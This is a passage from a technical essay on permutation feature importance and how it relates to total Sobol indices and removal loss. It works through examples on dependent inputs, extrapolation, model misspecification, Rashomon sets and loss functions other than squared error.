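Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) also study M_j in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*. They start from the removal loss, which they call LOCO, and worry that it is close to zero for an input that m depends on strongly if other inputs can replace it. So they ask what the removal loss would be if X_j were independent of the other inputs. They keep m, the distribution of X_j and the joint distribution of X_-j, and remove only the dependence between X_j and X_-j. Among all distributions in which X_j is independent of the other inputs, this one is closest to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

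Without X_j, the best predictor in this hypothetical population is B, the average of m over the overall distribution of X_j. The removal loss is the mean squared distance of m from B, with X_j drawn independently of X_-j:

decorrelated LOCO = E[(m(X_j', X_-j) − B)²] = M_j

So decorrelated LOCO and the marginal total index are the same quantity. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) divides it by Var(X_j), which gives b² for a linear function where X_j has coefficient b. By construction, the index doesn't change with the correlation between X_j and the other inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose of the analysis. Like permutation importance, the index requires values of m at combinations of inputs that the data may rarely contain.

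The index in Borgonovo and colleagues' theorem for independent copies does not in general equal Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO, even leaving aside the division by Var(X_j), although Borgonovo and colleagues state that it does. Their formula for the index is half the mean squared difference between m at an actual case and m at the same case with X_j replaced, which is PI_j/2. The original value of X_j comes from the joint distribution with its own X_-j, and only the replacement is independent. In Verdinelli and Wasserman's definition, X_j never comes from the joint distribution.

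Another measure in Verdinelli and Wasserman's later article, which they present as a separate option related to a quantity from causal inference, makes the difference easy to see. It draws two values of X_j without regard to the other inputs and takes half the mean squared difference between the resulting values of m, again divided by Var(X_j). By the argument behind Jansen's formula, this equals decorrelated LOCO. Permutation importance replaces one of the two draws with the observed value of X_j.

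From the decomposition, the gap between the two quantities is

PI_j/2 − M_j = (T_j + D_j − M_j)/2

It is zero if X_j is independent of the other inputs or m is additive, since T_j + D_j equals M_j in both cases. It can also be zero by coincidence, as in the dependent harvest example, where the treatments interact but T_j + D_j and M_j are both 5 because exactly half of the plots get fertiliser.

Otherwise the gap can be large. In the example with the switch, half the permutation importance of X_1 is 2.04 and its decorrelated LOCO is 1.13. In the example where shuffling understates the total index, half the permutation importance is 0.325 and decorrelated LOCO is 0.25. If we swap the probabilities in that second example, so that X_1 is nonzero 20% of the time when X_2 = 1 and 80% of the time when X_2 = 0, decorrelated LOCO is still 0.25, but half the permutation importance drops to 0.175.

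## What changes when the fitted model is wrong, on the data or away from them

A fitted model can differ from the regression function at input combinations that occur in the population or at combinations that never occur. Any difference at combinations that occur raises the model's expected loss, so an analyst with enough test data can detect it. At combinations that never occur, the model's predictions don't affect its loss until someone shuffles a column and creates those combinations. Both kinds of error change the permutation importance but not the total index T_j.

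### Three numbers for one input

The simplest case has one input. Let Y = bX + noise, where X has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the fitted model is f = cX. Its expected loss is (b − c)² plus the noise variance. With an independent copy of X, the loss becomes b² + c² plus the noise variance. The importance is the difference:

PI(f) = 2bc

Twice the total index is 2b² for the regression function and 2c² for the fitted model. The latter is also the mean squared change in the fitted model's predictions. Subtracting 2c² from 2bc leaves 2c(b − c), the cross term from the squared-loss expansion.

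| b | c | PI(f) = 2bc | Twice the index of f, 2c² | Twice the index of m, 2b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When b and c have the same sign, the importance is the geometric mean of the other two numbers, so it lies between them.

In the last row, the importance is zero even though the model depends on X. The input has no effect on the outcome, so the model's predictions are as bad with the true value as with a random one. Suppose a lender's model penalises applicants from certain postcodes, and postcode is unrelated to repayment and the other inputs. Scrambling the postcodes would leave the expected loss unchanged, so an auditor who relied on permutation importance would wrongly conclude that the model ignores them. Measuring how much the predictions change when the postcodes are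 scrambled would reveal the dependence.

With several inputs, errors about one of them can affect the importance of another. The covariance formula for a linear model's importance extends to additive models, as Fisher and colleagues note. If f(X) = g(X_j) + h(X_-j), then

PI_j(f) = 2Cov(Y, g(X_j)) − 2Cov(g(X_j), h(X_-j))

Under squared-error loss, the permutation importance of X_j in an additive model g(X_j) + h(X_-j) is twice the covariance between g(X_j) and Y − h(X_-j), the part of the outcome that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Mistakes in h affect this importance only through the covariance between g(X_j) and h(X_-j). That covariance is zero if X_j is independent of the other inputs, so mistakes in h matter only when X_j and the other inputs are dependent.

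For example, let Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and let f = X_1 + cX_2. The coefficient of X_1 is correct for every c, but the importance of X_1 is 2 + 1.8(1 − c). It rises from 2 when c = 1 to 2.9 when c = 0.5, because X_1 is correlated with the part of X_2 that f leaves out.

### When scrambling an input helps

An input can have negative importance if the model has the sign of its effect wrong. In the row with c = −1, scrambling the input lowers the loss from 4 to 2, excluding noise.

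With correlated inputs, an input can have negative importance even when its coefficient has the right sign. If c = 3 in the two-input example, the importance of X_1 is −1.6. The model exaggerates the effect of X_2, so its predictions are too high when X_2 is high. X_1 is usually high in the same cases, so replacing it with an unrelated value lowers those predictions and offsets some of the exaggeration. Reversing the sign of X_1's coefficient in response to the negative score would be a mistake, because the error is in the coefficient of X_2.

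A slightly negative estimate often reflects only sampling error, which frequently pushes estimates below zero when the true importance is zero or close to it.

### Models that shrink effects

Many fitting methods deliberately make effects smaller than the data suggest, because this reduces the influence of noise. Ridge regression, for instance, minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, Dong and Rudin show that the importance of input j in the resulting model is

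PI_j = 2E[X_jY]² / (Var(X_j) + λ)

With b = 1, Var(X) = 1 and λ = 1, the fitted coefficient is 0.5 and the permutation importance is 1, half its value for m. Twice the fitted model's total index is only 0.5. Shrinkage therefore makes both quantities smaller than 2T_j, but it reduces the permutation importance less.

If all the inputs have the same variance, ridge regression scales every importance by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change, but if the variances differ, the ranking can change a lot. Suppose a second input has a variance of 0.01 and a true coefficient of 10. It contributes as much variance to m as the first input does, so the two total indices are equal. But ridge regression penalizes the squared coefficient, so it shrinks the second coefficient by a much larger factor than the first. With λ = 1, the importance of the second input is 0.02, a fiftieth of the first's.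 Rescaling the inputs to equal variance before fitting would remove this difference.

### Scores from the training data

Flexible models tend to fit some of the noise in their training data, and scoring importance on the same data hides this. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that when a linear model is fitted by least squares, the importance of input j on the training data, averaged over all permutations, is twice its squared coefficient times its sample variance. For a single input with variance 1, true coefficient b and fitted coefficient c, this is 2c², whereas on new data the expected importance would be 2bc. On the training data, the cross term between the model's errors and the change in its predictions averages to zero, because least squares makes those errors uncorrelated with every input in the model.

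If an input has no effect, b = 0 and its expected importance on new data is exactly zero for any value of c. Its importance on the training data is 2c², which is positive unless c is zero. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, c has a variance of about 0.01, so the training importance averages about 0.02.

That is a small error, but a more flexible model can make it as large as the outcome's own variation. Suppose Y is pure noise, independent of X, and an analyst grows a decision tree on X until every leaf contains a single case. On the training data, the tree reproduces each outcome, so its loss is zero. After X is shuffled, the tree predicts each case with some other case's outcome, and the mean squared difference between two independent outcomes is 2Var(Y). X therefore gets an importance of 2Var(Y), the highest value that any input independent of the others could have under m. On new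 data, the tree's loss is 2Var(Y) both before and after the shuffle, so the importance is zero.

The forest packages that Bénard and colleagues inspected avoid this problem by scoring held-out cases. But an analyst can still pass the training rows to a function meant for test data, and the scores will look normal.

### Combinations that never occur

More test data would expose all the errors described so far, but no amount of data can determine what a model should predict at combinations of feature values that never occur. For example, let X_2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X_2 = 1, X_1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and when X_2 = 0, X_1 is 0. Suppose Y = X_1 plus noise. The models f = X_1 and f = X_1X_2 then both equal the regression function in every case that can occur.

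| X_1 | X_2 | Share of real cases | Share after shuffling X_1 | Prediction of X_1 | Prediction of X_1X_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| ±1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | ±1 | 0 |

The total index T_1 is 0.5 for both models, because the variance of X_1 is 1 when X_2 = 1 and 0 when X_2 = 0. But shuffling X_1 turns half of the cases into impossible ones, and the models disagree in the last row of the table, so PI_1 is 1 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

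A third model could predict ±K in that last row instead of ±1 or 0. It would still be right in every possible case, and the importance of X_1 would be 0.75 + K²/4. With K = 10 that is 25.75, for an outcome whose variance, apart from noise, is 0.5. Given the distribution of the data, the importance of X_1 here is at least 0.75 but can be arbitrarily large. An engineer with a simulator could run the missing combinations to see which model is right. With observational data, an analyst could choose between the models only by relying on a theory about how the inputs work.

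Duplicated inputs are an extreme case. If X_1 and X_2 are always equal and have variance 1, every model of the form

f = aX_1 + (1 − a)X_2

predicts the same number in every real case. T_1 is zero, but the permutation importance is 2a², which can be any non-negative number. The value of a depends entirely on the fitting method. Ridge regression splits the coefficient evenly, since that gives the smallest sum of squares, and each input then has an importance of 0.5. A method that adds inputs one at a time would pick one of the two and stop, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Shuffling the two columns as a group never creates an impossible case, and the pair's joint importance is 2 for every value of a.

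The same problem occurs in real data, in less tidy forms. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model has both sex and pregnancy status as inputs, shuffling pregnancy status would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that if a model is poor because of bad data or careless tuning, misleading importance scores are a problem with the model, not the measure. They think an importance measure can at most be expected to describe the available model accurately. But they treat extrapolation as a problem with the measure, and list avoiding it among the properties that a good measure should have. This distinction seems right, because an analyst can find and fix a model that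 predicts badly on real cases. With extrapolation the analyst has nothing to fix, since no test that the data allow would show either X_1 or X_1X_2 to be a poor model.

### The ten-input test

Several simulation studies in the 2000s had found that random forests give correlated inputs too much permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch set out to explain why, and their 2019 preprint became a 2021 journal article with Zhou as a third author. Their test uses a linear function, so that the right answer is known:

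Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_10 + noise

Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the inputs are independent except X_1 and X_2, which have a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. (The inputs are uniform, so the parameter describes the pair of normal variables from which the simulation derives X_1 and X_2.)

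The permutation importance of an input for m is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, which is 1/12. This gives 0.17 for each of the first five inputs and 0.24 for X_9. These values do not depend on the correlation because m is additive.

Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear regression, a random forest, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units to simulated data sets of 2,000 cases. They shuffled each column of the training data, ranked the ten inputs by importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. For the forests, they also computed scores from the cases left out of each tree's training sample.

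All the models ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forests and networks ranked X_1 and X_2 above X_3, X_4 and X_5, even though all five have the same coefficient, and often above X_9, whose true importance is 44% higher. The forests' scores on left-out data showed the same pattern, so scoring on the training data can't be the whole explanation.

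In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of X_1 and X_2 to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below X_3, X_4 and X_5. They tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the pair rank above the other three. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong they only reduced the error and never gave the pair its correct rank.

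### Why forests and networks went wrong

Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, where Y depends only on X_1. The data lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling X_2 spreads the cases over the whole square, including two corners that contained almost no data before.

A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner of the input space must also extend to where there are data. Suppose both inputs are 0.9 and the shuffle changes X_2 to 0.1. In some trees, the new point shares a leaf with cases where both inputs are high, and the prediction stays near 0.9. In others, it shares a leaf with cases where both are low, and the prediction drops to about 0.1. If the trees divided evenly, the forest would average these to about 0.5. The correct answer is still 0.9, because X_2 has no effect, so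 the shuffle increases the loss and X_2 appears to matter.

Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that this doesn't explain why X_1 and X_2 both gained importance in the ten-input test, where both have real effects. Their explanation for that gain is that two correlated inputs with effects in the same direction produce a stronger combined signal, so the trees split on them more often. Forests usually flatten an input's effect near the edges of its range, and the extra splits reduce this flattening for X_1 and X_2. This second mechanism involves errors on the data, where the forest is less wrong about the correlated pair than about the other inputs.

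Neural networks behaved differently. Averaged over 100 networks trained on separate samples, the predictions in the empty corners were reasonable, but individual networks varied widely there. That variation is enough to inflate the importance. Suppose the predictions are right on average at every point, and write V(x) for their variance across training samples at the point x. On new data, the average importance is then

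average PI_j(f) = PI_j(m) + E[V(X_j', X_-j)] − E[V(X)]

The last two terms are the average variance at shuffled points and at real ones. If X_j is independent of the other inputs, shuffled and real points have the same distribution, and the terms cancel. If the inputs are dependent, shuffling moves points to places where the networks' predictions differ, and the score rises.

The same formula gives an excess even when the linear model is correctly specified. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation r, and n training cases, the excess is about 2r²/(1 − r²) times the noise variance divided by n. At r = 0.9, this is about 8.5 times the noise variance divided by n. That was negligible with 2,000 cases and hardly any noise, but it could matter in a noisy study with 50 patients.

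Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with different software and reproduced only part of the result. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest again gave X_1 and X_2 too much importance, but the linear model and the neural network gave them about the same scores as when the inputs were independent. They describe these scores as departures from the "ground truth" of 0.033, which is twice the total index of X_1. But the permutation importance of X_1 for m is still 0.17, so the scores from the linear model and the network were correct.

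The network was almost perfect, with a mean squared error of about 0.01, the noise variance. The forest's error was 0.12, so its mean squared distance from m was about 0.11 on ordinary cases from the same population. That is two-thirds of the importance being estimated. Forests clearly do extrapolate, but it is hard to tell from this test how much of the inflation comes from the empty corners and how much from errors on the data.

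Hooker and Mentch's example with real data is harder still to interpret. They used a random forest to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the usual way, but low when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest on the shuffled data. They warn that an analyst might keep temperature instead of year, which could harm the later analysis. That is fair advice for choosing inputs. But temperature depends on other inputs, such as the season, so the two scores would differ even if the original forest were equal to m, and the difference between them isn't evidence of extrapolation.

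### House prices in Boston

The most accurate of several models on real cases can still have the least believable importance scores. Borgonovo and colleagues found this with a widely used data set of house values in 506 areas around Boston, with 13 inputs. The values, in thousands of dollars, have a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84.3. The three best models on test data were a linear regression with a term for every pair of inputs (R² of about 0.92), a neural network (0.85) and a random forest (0.80).

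The most important input in the linear model was ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large plots. Its permutation importance was about 220, equivalent to a drop of 2.6 in R². This exceeds the ceiling of 2Var(Y), or 168.6, so it cannot be true both that the model equals m and that ZN is independent of the other inputs. When Borgonovo and colleagues chose replacement values that were plausible given the other inputs, the importance of ZN fell to about 0.72 and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. The property tax rate and access to main roads became the most important inputs.

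The fall from 220 to 0.72 doesn't by itself prove that the model extrapolated badly, because dependence between the inputs could produce both the high score and the fall even for a perfect model. The predictions are stronger evidence. When ZN was shuffled freely, their distribution had a long, heavy tail that disappeared when the replacements were plausible. Borgonovo and colleagues also examined the model with SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions that likewise mixes values from different cases. For one house worth 8.8, which the model priced at 6.0, this mixing produced a prediction of about −1,000, or minus a million dollars, which is clearly an error of the model.

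Pairwise terms make such predictions likely. With 13 inputs there are 78 pairs, so the regression had 92 coefficients to estimate from about 400 training cases. When two inputs move together, the data provide little information about the effect of their product at unusual combinations, and the product can grow without limit as the combination gets more extreme. The linear model had done best in the ten-input test because the true function was linear, which made the model's extrapolations correct.

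Switching to plausible replacements changed the forest's scores much less, probably because a forest averages observed outcomes and so can't predict a value outside the range of the training data. It still makes errors in regions without data, but their size is limited. The change in the network's scores was in between. Its importance score for access to main roads was about four times as high under free shuffling as with plausible replacements, although the same inputs ranked highest in both cases.

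The size of the correction also depends on how the replacements are generated. A second method, which uses artificial inputs called knockoffs, lowered the importance of ZN in the linear model only to 54. Both methods are meant to produce plausible values, but their results differ by a factor of 75.

### The range across good models

Under free shuffling, the top input was ZN for the linear model, while the top inputs were road access and the tax rate for the network, and the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms for the forest. Some of this disagreement comes from bad extrapolation, but good models can also disagree without it. Suppose Y = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2 + noise, where the inputs and the noise all have variance 1 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.99. The importance of X_1 for m is 0.5. A model that uses X_1 alone has an expected loss only 0.005 higher than m's, too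 little to notice in most data sets, but the importance of X_1 for that model is 1.99. For a model that uses X_2 alone, the importance of X_1 is zero.

Fisher and colleagues respond by reporting the range of an input's importance across a set of good models. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The models in the class whose expected loss is within ε of the reference model's form a Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest importance of the input among these models.

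In the example, with m as the reference and a tolerance of 0.01 (1% of the noise variance), the importance of X_1 ranges from practically zero to 2.9 across the good models whose two coefficients add up to 1. Such a wide range shows that the data do not determine how much a good model must rely on X_1. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class needs the input. If the upper end is low, no good model relies on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

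The range doesn't show how the importance of one input depends on that of another. Dong and Rudin therefore keep the importances of all the inputs together for each good model, and call the set a variable importance cloud. In the example, the cloud would show that when X_1 has an importance of 1.99 in a model, X_2 has none, and vice versa. Two separate ranges would not rule out a good model that relies on neither input.

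Fisher and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS risk scores from Broward County. They counted a model as good if its loss was at most about 10% above that of their reference model. Scrambling race and sex multiplied the loss of these models by between 1.00 and 1.56, while scrambling age, prior offences and the felony indicator multiplied it by between 1.77 and 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on the second group. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly. These ranges apply to COMPAS itself only if the class contains a good model that relies on each group as much as COMPAS does.

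A similar assumption limits what we can learn from the range about the regression function. In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues used linear models to estimate the importance of two inputs for a curved m. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true importance at least 95% of the time, but were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals, which follow a single fitted model and had begun to fail. With stronger curvature both kinds failed, mainly because no good linear model had the right importance. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, since the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

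Model class reliance also uses shuffled data, so the class determines how much extrapolation can affect the result. In the example with three possible values of X_1, a class that contained only X_1 and X_1X_2 would give a range of 0.75 to 1. A class that allowed any prediction at impossible combinations would give a range with no upper bound. The COMPAS analysis avoided this by limiting the complexity of its models. That limit produced the upper value of 3.61, the highest ratio that any model in the class could reach, however well or badly it predicted. Fisher and colleagues note that the true reliance of COMPAS on age, prior offences and the felony indicator could therefore be higher.

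## What changes under other losses

So far the loss has been squared error, but Breiman first computed permutation scores by counting misclassified cases, and analysts who predict probabilities often use log loss. Permutation importance is defined for any loss function, but the total index is a variance, so it is less obvious what should replace it under other losses.

T_j is also the removal loss under squared error, and this meaning carries over. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define an input's importance as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses without it. For a loss function L, this gives the generalised total index:

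G_j = min_g E[L(Y, g(X_-j))] − min_f E[L(Y, f(X))]

The minima are over all functions of the available inputs.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues define the generalised index by putting the conditional means E[Y | X_-j] and m(X) into the loss. For squared loss, and for log loss with a binary outcome, those means are the best predictions, so this definition agrees with one that uses the best predictions for the loss. Under absolute error the best prediction is a median, so the two definitions can differ. HiDimStat's documentation page *Total Sobol Index* applies the index to squared loss and log loss, but its formula subtracts the two expected losses in the wrong order, which would make every importance negative.

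For every loss, if f is the best predictor, then PI_j(f) is at least G_j. Shuffling a column turns f into a randomised way of predicting from the other inputs, which can't have a lower expected loss than the best predictor from those inputs. The factor of two holds only for some losses.

### One input and three losses

Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0. X is the only input, and without it, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.5. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. For classification error, the model predicts the more likely class.

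| Loss | With X | Without X | X shuffled | G | PI | PI / G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Log | 0.325 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.879 | 2.39 |
| Classification error | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the log-loss row, a model with the true value of X gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. Its expected loss is therefore −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. With the wrong value of X, the two probabilities swap and the expected loss is 2.083. Shuffling makes the value wrong half of the time, so the expected loss after shuffling is the average of the two, 1.204.

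The ratios for log loss and classification error also depend on how common each value of X is. If X = 1 in 30% of cases, the squared-loss figures are 0.269 and 0.134, still a ratio of 2. The log-loss figures are 0.738 and 0.316, a ratio of 2.34, and the classification figures are 0.336 and 0.24, a ratio of 1.4.

### Log loss and mutual information

Under log loss, the generalised total index is a standard quantity from information theory. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, show that the expected log loss of the true probabilities is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains when the inputs are known. Without X_j it is H(Y | X_-j), so

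G_j = H(Y | X_-j) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X_j | X_-j)

This difference is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X_j when the other inputs are known. The inputs don't need to be independent.

Permutation importance contains this quantity and a second one. Write P for the true class probabilities given all the inputs, P' for the probabilities that the same model gives after an independent copy replaces X_j, and Q for the true probabilities given X_-j alone. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

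D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

is the extra expected log loss from predicting Q when the truth is P. The permutation importance of the true probabilities is therefore the average of D(P ‖ P'). Splitting the logarithm at Q gives

PI_j = E[Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))] + E[Σ_y P(y) ln(Q(y) / P'(y))]

The first sum is D(P ‖ Q), and its average is the conditional mutual information. In the second sum, suppose that X_j is independent of the other inputs. Once X_-j is fixed, P and P' are then independent draws from the same distribution, with mean Q. Averaging over P replaces P(y) with Q(y), which leaves D(Q ‖ P'), and this has the same average as D(Q ‖ P). So with independent inputs,

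PI_j = E[D(P ‖ Q)] + E[D(Q ‖ P)]

In the example, these parts are 0.368 and 0.511, which add up to 0.879.

Palomar and Verdú's *Lautum Information* (2008) studies mutual information with the arguments of its divergence reversed. The paper explains the difference using a gambler who gets a tip about a race. Mutual information measures how much faster the gambler's wealth grows with a good tip, while lautum information measures how much the gambler loses by trusting a tip unrelated to the race. A model with a shuffled column is like a gambler whose good tips have been swapped for useless ones without warning. It loses the benefit of X_j and does even worse because it still relies on the irrelevant value.

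Palomar and Verdú prove that lautum information is at least as large as mutual information in several common cases. One is the binary symmetric channel, in which noise flips a transmitted 0 or 1 with a fixed probability. The example is such a channel, with a flip probability of 0.1, so the ratio is at least 2. Palomar and Verdú also give a counterexample to the general inequality. The inequality can fail when one value of the input is rare, too. If 1% of people carry a gene variant that raises their risk of a disease from 1% to 40%, the variant's importance under log loss is 0.0162 and its generalised total index is 0.0111, a ratio of 1.46, which is below 2.

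### Where the exact factor of two comes from

The same split works for squared loss, with squared distance in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Squared distance is the same in both directions. Predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.16 to the loss, and so does predicting 0.9 when the truth is 0.5. Each of the two parts therefore equals T_j, and their sum is 2T_j.

The same reasoning applies to any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is minimised only by predicting the true probabilities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) explains that, for such a loss, the extra expected loss from a wrong prediction is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Examples include squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaging any Bregman divergence over independent P and P' gives the same two parts,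 and the average of D(P ‖ Q) is the generalised total index. The ratio is exactly 2 when the average divergence between P and Q is the same in both directions. The Brier score, which is squared loss applied to class probabilities, meets this condition for any number of classes, so the factor of two also holds for classification under that score.

Research on predictive uncertainty uses the same algebra. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) compares the predictions of two models drawn at random from those that could have produced the data, whereas permutation importance compares predictions at two values of an input. The average divergence between the two models' predictions is again a mutual information plus its reverse. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper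 Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) defines the corresponding quantities for other proper losses.

### Log loss when the model is nearly certain

The log-loss ratio in the example rises quickly as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. In each row, X is again 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| P(Y = 1) when X = 1 and when X = 0 | PI | G | PI / G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 2.01 |
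| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.879 | 0.368 | 2.39 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.252 | 0.637 | 3.53 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 3.446 | 0.685 | 5.03 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.693 | infinite |

When an input moves the probabilities only slightly, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is nearly symmetric and the ratio is close to 2. In the last row, the model always assigns probability 1 to the correct outcome. After shuffling, it assigns probability 0 to the correct outcome half of the time, and the logarithm of zero makes its expected loss infinite. Removing X raises the expected loss by only 0.693, because the best prediction without X is 0.5. Palomar and Verdú likewise note that lautum information is infinite when two values each occur but never occur together, while mutual information stays finite for variables with finitely many values.

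Software can avoid infinite scores by replacing a predicted probability of zero with a tiny number, but then the score depends on that number. In the last row, replacing zero with 10⁻¹⁵ gives an importance of 17.3, and replacing it with 10⁻⁷ gives 8.1.

A high log-loss importance may mean that the model is overconfident. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but a model predicts 0.999 and 0.001. Its log loss before permutation is 0.692, hardly better than the 0.693 from ignoring X and predicting 0.5. Yet the log-loss importance of X for this model is 2.76, more than three times its value for the true probabilities. Under squared loss the importance rises only from 0.32 to 0.40, and under classification error it doesn't change.

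### Classification error

Under squared loss, shuffling X raises the loss more than removing it does, because a random prediction is worse than the average prediction. Under classification error, the model has to name a class, so it can't predict an average. If both classes are equally likely without X, a random guess is as good as any other, and shuffling raises the loss no more than removal does, which is why the ratio in the example is 1.

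When X = 1 in 30% of cases, Y = 1 in 34% of them. Without X, the best prediction is always 0, which is wrong 34% of the time, 24 percentage points more than the original 10%. The shuffled model still predicts 1 in 30% of cases, but at random, and is wrong 43.6% of the time, an increase of 33.6 points. In this symmetric example, if X = 1 in a proportion q of cases and q is at most one half, the ratio of the increase from shuffling X to the increase from removing it is 2(1 − q), which lies between 1 and 2.

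Without the symmetry, the ratio can be much higher. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability again, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.55 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0. Without X, the best guess is always 0, and the error rises only from 0.275 to 0.325. Shuffling X instead raises it from 0.275 to 0.5. The importance is 0.225 and the generalised total index is 0.05, a ratio of 4.5.

Under classification error, an input that helps predict Y can also have zero importance. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.6 when X = 0. The more likely class is 1 either way, so neither shuffling nor removing X changes any predicted class, and both measures are zero. The importance is 0.045 under squared loss and 0.134 under log loss. The gene variant multiplies a person's risk by 40, but even carriers will probably stay healthy, so a classifier predicts "healthy" for everyone and the variant gets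 a score of zero.

These cases contradict a remark in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. The remark includes classification accuracy among the measures for which the generalised total index is zero only if X_j adds no information about Y. The proposition behind it requires the best prediction to be unique and a function of the true probabilities. The most likely class can meet that requirement, but it is the same whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.6, so the requirement is too weak to support the conclusion.

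### Comparing scores from different metrics

In the first example, the same input scored 0.32 under squared loss, 0.879 under log loss and 0.4 under classification error, so the size of a permutation score means little unless the analyst states the loss. Halving the score gives the removal loss only for squared loss and closely related losses. For log loss, half the score is 0.439, which is 19% too high. For classification error, half the score is 0.2, but the removal loss is 0.4. Breiman's scores are increases in misclassification rate, so halving them would not give total indices.

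Some analysts rescale the scores. Williamson and colleagues divide by the loss of the best constant prediction, which gives R² for squared loss and an analogous measure, based on the deviance, for log loss. This removes the units, but the generalised total index of X still differs between the losses, at 0.64 for squared loss and 0.53 for log loss. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) points out that what counts as a "large" importance depends on the scale of the metric, and divides each score by that of a random noise input. But a noise input has no importance for m, so a better model or a larger test set should push the divisor towards zero. The rescaled scores could then grow even if the real inputs mattered no more.

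Rankings are safer to compare, but they can change too. *AICO* (2025), which scores inputs by masking them, reports one test in which switching from log loss to squared loss made the scores smaller but left the ranking unchanged. It also warns that the choice of loss can affect rankings. A small example shows how. Half of a group of patients are at low risk of a disease, and half are at high risk. Exposure A affects only the low-risk half, raising their risk from 1% to 11%. Exposure B affects only the high-risk half, raising theirs from 45% to 60%. Each exposure is present in half of the patients, independently of the other exposure and of the risk group.

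| Importance for the true probabilities | Exposure A | Exposure B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.0025 | 0.0056 |
| Log loss | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Classification error | 0 | 0.0375 |

Exposure B ranks first under squared loss and classification error because it moves the probability further and changes the predicted class. Log loss ranks A first because it heavily penalises a model for giving a probability of 1% to something that happens 11% of the time. The generalised total indices rank the exposures in the same order as the importances under each loss, so the ranking would still depend on the loss if removal replaced shuffling.

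## Ways to make the two measures agree again

Dependence between the inputs breaks the factor of two because an independent copy of X_j does not preserve its relationship with the other inputs. A conditional copy, written X̃_j, preserves it because it is drawn from the distribution of X_j given the other inputs. A case with X̃_j in place of X_j therefore has the same distribution as a real case.

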